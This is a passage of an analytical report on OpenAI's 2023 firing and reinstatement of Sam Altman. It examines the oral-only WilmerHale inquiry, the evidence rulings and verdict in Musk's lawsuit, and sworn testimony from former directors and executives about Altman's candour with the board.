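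OpenAI had also already taken on some of the risk of waiving privilege by publishing its lawyers' conclusions. In February 2026 Musk asked the court to keep the inquiry from the jury, arguing that OpenAI would offer a one-sided summary while limiting scrutiny of the investigation's scope and independence, according to PYMNTS's *Musk Moves to Exclude Law Firm's OpenAI Probe From Jury* (2026). His lawyers objected to "selective privilege disclosures".

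Judge Gonzalez Rogers gave Musk most of what he wanted. In *Pretrial Order No. 2* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), she allowed witnesses to testify that OpenAI had consulted lawyers about the firing. She did not allow defence witnesses to tell jurors that a prominent law firm had conducted an independent investigation on which OpenAI relied, and she saw no basis for admitting the press release. She wrote that going into the scope or nature of the inquiry would require "a mini-trial on the investigation itself". She did not decide whether OpenAI had waived its privilege.

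Her ruling was about evidence, not what a board owes the public. But OpenAI had asked the public to accept a conclusion based on a well-known firm's name, with no way to test the work behind it. She had wanted to keep the jury out of much the same position.

The argument for protecting witnesses is harder to answer. Branwen wrote that he had been told the investigators "were not offering confidentiality". If so, OpenAI had not promised witnesses secrecy. But his claim is second-hand, and the investigators may only have given the standard warning in American corporate investigations, that attorney-client privilege belongs to the company, which may waive it. Even without a promise, the board had good reason to protect junior employees who had talked.

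### What a fuller account might have contained

OpenAI could have published something between a 200-word list of findings and the complete file, such as a report with names and identifying details blacked out. Redaction protects witnesses well when many people saw the same events, but poorly when only one or two did, because colleagues can guess who spoke. In a company of about 770 people, it might not have hidden a senior executive's identity for long.

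A factual narrative, written for publication from the start, would have been better. The Special Committee could have set out the main incidents in order, with what Altman told the directors, what turned out to be true and how he explained any discrepancy. It could have relied on board papers and the directors' recollections, and left out the employees' interviews. Musk might still have argued that this waived privilege over the rest of the inquiry's material, and a court might have agreed with him in part. But by taking that risk, the board would have given people an explanation they could assess.

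Companies sometimes publish long reports of investigations into their conduct. Farrow pointed to the reports on the energy trader Enron and the telephone company WorldCom, which WilmerHale produced under an earlier name and which ran to hundreds of pages. Both companies had committed enormous accounting frauds and were already bankrupt when the reports appeared, so they had much less to protect than OpenAI did. The reports show that a law firm's findings about senior executives can be published in detail, but not that a healthy company would normally choose to publish them.

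Starbucks was still thriving when the law firm Covington & Burling published a civil rights audit of the company, following accusations of racial bias. An audit of policies is less delicate than an inquiry into whether a sitting chief executive misled his board, and less likely to lead to a lawsuit from him.

Neither precedent fits OpenAI closely, and ordinary corporate practice favours the new board, but the purpose of the inquiry weakens the board's case. James Park, who teaches corporate governance at UCLA, expected the investigation to help the new board make credible decisions. He warned Bloomberg Law that secrecy "could send a negative message" and make OpenAI look as if it had something to hide. A company that investigates itself mainly to find and fix a problem can keep the results private, but it has to share some of what it found if it also wants to restore other people's trust.

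### No written report

In April 2026, Farrow and Marantz reported that WilmerHale had delivered its findings orally and that no written report had ever existed. "They kept it out of writing," Farrow told The Verge, adding that he and Marantz had confirmed this. He said many of the legal experts he consulted found this extraordinary and many people inside OpenAI were shocked. For the previous two years, the dispute had been about a document. O'Brien and Hadero wrote in March 2024 that OpenAI "did not release the full report", and PYMNTS wrote in February 2026 that the company had not made the report public.

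A careful reader could have suspected earlier that there was no written report. In its March 2024 summary, OpenAI refers to a "review" and to "findings" but never to a written report, and says that WilmerHale "briefed the Special Committee several times" on its progress and conclusions. In December 2023, Bloomberg Law had called it a key question whether the firm would produce a written report.

Some written records of the inquiry must exist. WilmerHale's lawyers presumably took notes in their dozens of interviews, and the exhibits that Gonzalez Rogers excluded contained draft board resolutions connected with the inquiry. But nobody seems to have combined the evidence into a reasoned account that others could check.

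If a client is worried mainly about lawsuits, it is prudent for lawyers to advise an oral briefing. Opponents in a lawsuit will ask for any written report, and a report is easier to leak than a conversation. OpenAI had a hostile litigant and a history of leaks.

Because no written report existed, the board could not have released "the WilmerHale report" that critics demanded, even in redacted form. The decision that matters is the board's earlier one not to have a report written. The reasons for confidentiality justify withholding a report much better than they justify not having one, because a board can commission a written report and keep it private. Directors who join later can then read it and, if the chief executive's honesty comes into question again, compare the new complaint with the old ones.

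Accounts differ on whether later directors heard the findings. Altman told Farrow and Marantz that he believed everyone who joined the board after his reinstatement had received the oral briefings. An anonymous person with direct knowledge of the matter called this "an absolute, outright lie", in a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16* (2026). Farrow thinks Altman's claim was untrue, though he allows that Altman may have been misinformed. OpenAI's summary mentions briefings only to the Special Committee, which is consistent with the anonymous person's account but doesn't rule out later briefings.

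If the accuser is right, some of the directors responsible for supervising Altman knew little more about WilmerHale's findings than the public did. That would be a worse failure than not publishing the report. Outsiders can disagree about how much a private company should tell them, but few would argue that a board should keep its own members from knowing why their predecessors fired the chief executive.

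The scope of the inquiry is also in doubt. OpenAI described a broad look at management and governance, but Branwen had heard that it was "narrowly scoped to the firing". Mowshowitz, summarising the New Yorker article, wrote that it had concentrated on specific potential crimes. He dismissed it as "mostly fake", which is hard to reconcile with the months of interviews. The scope matters because, if the lawyers were looking mainly for crimes, "did not mandate removal" may mean little more than that they found none. A written report would normally state its scope on the first page.

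Altman's reply was about who had been briefed. Neither Farrow's interview nor the passages Mowshowitz quotes contain an explanation from OpenAI of why the findings were given only orally. Some board members told Farrow and Marantz that continuing questions about the inquiry's integrity could create "a need for another investigation".

Farrow noted that if OpenAI sells shares to the public, shareholders could use section 220 of Delaware's corporate law, which lets them inspect certain company records, to demand the underlying documents. They could not demand a report, because WilmerHale never wrote one. Farrow also mentioned stricter requirements for written public records of such investigations as one possible reform, but did not recommend any particular policy. OpenAI's new board could still ask WilmerHale to write down its findings, though the lawyers would now be relying on their notes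 and on memories more than two years old.

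## What former directors, books and sworn testimony later disclosed

WilmerHale left no written account of the firing, so outsiders have had to piece one together from the former directors' public remarks, reporters' books and the evidence in Musk's lawsuit. These disclosures came out over two and a half years and grew more specific.

### What Toner and McCauley said

Toner gave her first interview to the Wall Street Journal in December 2023, about a week after OpenAI made Altman's return official. She said the directors had fired him because they did not trust him, not because of safety, and that they had wanted to "strengthen OpenAI". But she declined to give specific reasons for the vote or to discuss her own dealings with Altman, according to Kanebridge News' *The OpenAI Board Member Who Clashed With Sam Altman Shares Her Side*. The interview added little to the November 17 statement,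 except that a director who had voted now said on the record that safety was not the reason.

The host of the podcast on which Toner later gave examples said Toner couldn't say much at first because an internal investigation was under way and she had been advised to keep quiet. That is a fair reason for her silence until March 2024, but it doesn't explain the board's silence in November 2023, before there was any investigation.

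In an essay published in The Economist on 26 May 2024, Toner and McCauley wrote that Altman's "long-standing patterns of behavior" had undermined the board's oversight of key decisions and internal safety protocols. They used the episode mainly to argue for regulation, concluding that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives" (quoted in Transformer).

Two days later, Toner gave examples in The TED AI Show's *What really went down at OpenAI and the future of regulation* (2024). She accused Altman of withholding information, misrepresenting what was happening at the company and, in some cases, "outright lying to the board". She said the directors learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. She also said Altman did not tell them that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests in young AI companies, while he presented himself as a director with no financial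 interest in OpenAI. According to Toner, he gave them inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes several times, and he lied to other directors to get her off the board.

Toner also said that in October 2023 two executives described a toxic atmosphere and "psychological abuse" to the directors, sent them screenshots, and said they did not believe Altman could change. She complained that the executives had since tried to play down what they told her.

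Toner's ChatGPT example is weaker than it sounds, because OpenAI released the chatbot as a low-key research preview that few people there expected to matter. Her example of the fund is stronger, because nobody disputes that Altman owned it. OpenAI had said in February 2024 that it put the fund in his name temporarily, to get started quickly, and that he had no financial interest in it. That answers the suspicion that he was enriching himself, but not the complaint that he didn't tell the directors about his ownership. Her remark about safety processes was potentially the most serious, but she did not describe a specific instance.

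She also damaged her case by saying that Altman had been fired from his previous job, running the start-up investor Y Combinator. Paul Graham, its co-founder, replied that Y Combinator had not wanted Altman to leave and had only asked him to choose between it and OpenAI. Being made to choose is close to being fired, but her claim let people argue about the word "fired" instead of what Altman had told OpenAI's directors.

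### The new board's reply

Taylor and Summers replied in The Economist on 30 May that they did not accept the former directors' claims. They said that both women had given WilmerHale ample input, and that the firm had rejected the idea that "any kind of AI safety concern" had required replacing Altman. Reuters' *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members* (2024) presented their reply as a rebuttal of claims about safety.

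In *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of OpenAI, called Taylor and Summers's argument an attack on a straw man. He pointed out that the prior board had complained about candour. Taylor and Summers never used that word, and they left out WilmerHale's finding of a breakdown in trust. The finding they quoted instead does not address Toner's complaint, which was about what Altman told the directors.

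Marcus is right about the main point, though he overstates it. Toner and McCauley had raised safety protocols in their essay, so Taylor and Summers did not invent the subject. He also argues that Altman must have contributed to the loss of trust, because otherwise OpenAI would have said the prior board imagined it. That is plausible, but OpenAI could also have wanted to spare the former directors.

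Taylor and Summers said they had found Altman "highly forthcoming" in six months of almost daily contact with the company. They were well placed to judge that, but their experience is weak evidence of what he told the previous board, because a chief executive reinstated after being fired for a lack of candour has good reason to be candid with the next one.

They addressed one example, writing that ChatGPT had been a research project built on a model that had already been available for more than eight months. They did not mention the startup fund or the safety processes.

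### What the books added

Two books published in 2025 described many of the missing incidents. In *The Optimist*, Keach Hagey reported that a safety committee run jointly with Microsoft had approved only one of three changes to GPT-4. Her account supported Toner's remark about inaccurate safety information.

Hagey also reported that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval, and that the directors did not hear about it from Altman. It matters how much Altman knew. Mowshowitz writes that he "allowed" the test, while *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* says only that he did not tell the board. Even if that was all he did, one of the company's few formal safety checks had failed and the people supervising it did not know.

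Hagey also reports that after Murati gave Altman critical feedback, he brought the head of human resources to their one-to-one meetings until Murati said she would not share her feedback with the board. According to Hagey, Altman had also promised both Sutskever and another senior researcher, Jakub Pachocki, that they could direct the company's research.

Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* likewise describes Sutskever and Murati telling the independent directors that they doubted Altman should lead the company to artificial general intelligence. The two books agree on a lot, but this is weaker confirmation than it appears because both reporters relied on insiders. Mowshowitz thinks Murati was probably one of Hagey's main sources. If so, Hagey's book and the Sutskever memo both partly repeat Murati's account.

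Some later evidence came from outside that circle. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) reports that Farrow and Marantz described "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations", drawing on documents compiled by several OpenAI staff, including Dario Amodei. Amodei left years before the firing. He now runs Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, which is a reason for caution about his judgment of Altman.

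### The Sutskever memo under oath

On 1 October 2025 lawyers for Musk and OpenAI questioned Sutskever about his memo to the independent directors. On its first page he had accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and setting them against one another. He confirmed that he had held this view and had wanted Altman dismissed.

Sutskever wrote the memo at the prompting of the independent directors. He had already been talking to them, and one, most likely D'Angelo, asked him for screenshots. The memo was therefore a one-sided case against Altman, written for people who were already considering removing him. Sutskever said he had been considering removal for at least a year, and had been waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly" with Altman. His complaints therefore predated November, but Altman's supporters can fairly say that Sutskever was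 waiting until he had the votes to remove Altman.

OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, then went through the memo page by page and asked Sutskever how he knew what he had written. Often his source was Murati. He had written that Y Combinator pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. Murati had told him this after hearing it from Lightcap, but Sutskever never asked Lightcap about it. He also relied on Murati when he wrote that the payments company Stripe had "essentially fired" Brockman. When Eddy asked why he had not checked with Brockman, he said it had not occurred to him.

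Sutskever had the same difficulty with one of the most serious charges, that Altman had lied to Murati about whether lawyers required a safety review for GPT-4 Turbo. He had not spoken to Jason Kwon, the lawyer in question, and did not know whether the model had gone through the review or whether Altman had wanted it to. In the memo he had suggested that the directors talk to particular employees, but he did not know whether they had.

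Sutskever conceded that he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge", and that second-hand knowledge should lead to further investigation. But he did not withdraw the charges. When Eddy asked whether he had since learned facts that changed his view of the GPT-4 Turbo episode, he said no. He knew about the dispute with Pachocki firsthand, because Altman had told him and Pachocki conflicting things about how the company would be run.

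Sutskever still had a financial stake in OpenAI and thought the company was probably paying his legal fees. Both would tend to make him gentler on Altman, so his refusal to disown the memo carries some weight. At the trial in May 2026, he confirmed that he had written it and said he had later backed Altman's return to save the company from destruction.

He also testified that, during the weekend after the firing, the directors held a call with Anthropic's leaders about a merger that would have put Anthropic in charge of OpenAI. He opposed the idea and remembered the other directors, especially Toner, as more open to it. The talks ended almost immediately because of practical obstacles. If the staff had known about them, many would probably have taken them as proof that the directors cared more about AI safety politics than about Altman's honesty.

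### The other witnesses

On 6 May 2026, the trial court played recorded testimony in which Murati said Altman had told her that OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the deployment safety board, an internal body that reviews models before release. *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* (Peters, 2026) treats this as the central point of her evidence. When a lawyer asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "no", according to Futurism's *Under Oath*.

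Murati's account was much better evidence than the same story in Sutskever's memo, because she was testifying under penalty of perjury about a conversation she had been part of. Her account alone could not establish what the lawyers had said, but Hagey had reported that the head lawyer denied giving the advice Altman attributed to him.

Murati also described Altman as "creating chaos" and saying one thing to one person and the opposite to another. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reports that she had nevertheless wanted him to stay as chief executive and had pressed the board for a fuller justification. The prior board's most important source thus confirmed much of what it believed about Altman but did not accept that he had to go, so her testimony does not prove that the firing was right.

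In a recorded deposition shown to the jury the next day, McCauley described "buckets of concerns": resistance to oversight, lies, and complaints from senior leaders. She spoke of "repeated crisis events" caused by Altman's behaviour and of a culture in which others had begun to copy his dishonesty (The Mendocino Voice (2026)). Toner, also on video, said the pattern concerned his "honesty and candor" and his resistance to the board's oversight. Both women were defending their own decision, but they had given essentially the same reasons since 2023, long before they testified.

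Shivon Zilis, who sat on the board when ChatGPT came out, supported one of Toner's examples. She testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about the release happening without any communication with the board. Zilis works for Musk's company Neuralink and has four children with him, so she was not a neutral witness. But if she is right, the directors objected to the launch at the time, rather than raising it only later as an excuse.

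Under questioning from Musk's lawyer on 12 May, Altman said he disagreed with the testimony that depicted him as dishonest, and called himself "an honest and trustworthy businessperson" (Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). This general denial is hard to weigh against particular incidents. On the safety approvals, for example, he might have misremembered, relied on a mistaken colleague or deliberately misled the directors, and only the last would be lying.

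### What the verdict decided

On 18 May 2026, after deliberating for less than two hours, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for suing. They did not rule on the merits of his complaint (Fortune, 2026). Gonzalez Rogers said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for their finding about the deadline (Michigan Public, 2026).

So the verdict neither clears Altman of misleading the directors nor supports the prior board. Even a ruling on the merits might not have settled these issues, because Musk's case was about whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose. The jurors heard about the firing mainly because it was relevant to Altman's honesty and to how well the non-profit controlled the business.

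### The March 2024 summary beside the later evidence

The testimony does make it possible to check parts of what OpenAI published in March 2024.

| Finding in the March 2024 summary | Later evidence | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| The November 17 statement "accurately recounted the prior Board's decision and rationales" | Toner, McCauley and Sutskever all testified that the problem was Altman's honesty | Consistent |
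| The decision "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security" | Toner said the issue was trust, but some of the incidents concerned false information about safety reviews | Consistent if read narrowly, in tension if read broadly |
| The prior board acted without "a full inquiry" | Sutskever called the process rushed and had not checked several claims with the people involved | Consistent |
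| Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal" | Toner and McCauley accused him of lying to the board, and Murati said he had lied to her | Not addressed: OpenAI did not say whether WilmerHale thought he had lied |

These disclosures reflect rather well on WilmerHale. Nobody has shown that any finding OpenAI published was false, and the problem is mostly what OpenAI left out. Sutskever, whom the investigators interviewed, said he had no reason to doubt Taylor's and Summers's independence, though he felt too removed from the inquiry to judge its integrity.

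The finding on product safety is the hardest to judge. Suppose a chief executive tells his directors that three changes have passed a safety review when only one has. A director might think all three are safe and still be alarmed that he told her something untrue. A lawyer could accurately write that her concern was not about product safety, because it was about honesty. Toner's account of her motives fits that description.

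But the directors' job included making sure that OpenAI developed AI safely, and they could not do that without knowing which reviews had taken place. Toner said the inaccurate information had made it basically impossible for them to tell how well the safety processes worked. Schizer testified at the trial that a board could not accept a skipped review even if the model turned out to be safe. A reader of the summary would reasonably conclude that safety had nothing to do with the firing, but the evidence does not support so strong a conclusion.

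### What the directors could have disclosed

Later evidence shows that the prior board could have described more incidents in November 2023 without relying on Murati. Besides the GPT-4 approvals and the dispute over McCauley's words, it could have said that nobody had told the directors Altman owned the startup fund. That would have been an especially safe example, since records showed who owned the fund and truth is a defence to defamation. Sutskever could also have confirmed the conflicting promises about research, though describing them might have exposed Pachocki.

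The directors had good reason not to publish the charge about GPT-4 Turbo until they had a candid answer from Kwon about it. Calling him before the vote might have tipped off Altman. They could have asked him afterwards, but they might not have got one in the middle of a revolt. The 2024 quarrel over Y Combinator suggests that the memo's hearsay would also have been disputed in public, since Graham, Lightcap or Brockman could have contradicted a line of it within hours.

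After Toner described the incidents on a podcast in May 2024, the new board could no longer keep them secret by staying silent. Taylor and Summers publicly discussed one of them when they defended the release of ChatGPT. They could have addressed the safety approvals in the same way, by comparing what Altman told the directors with the committee's records.
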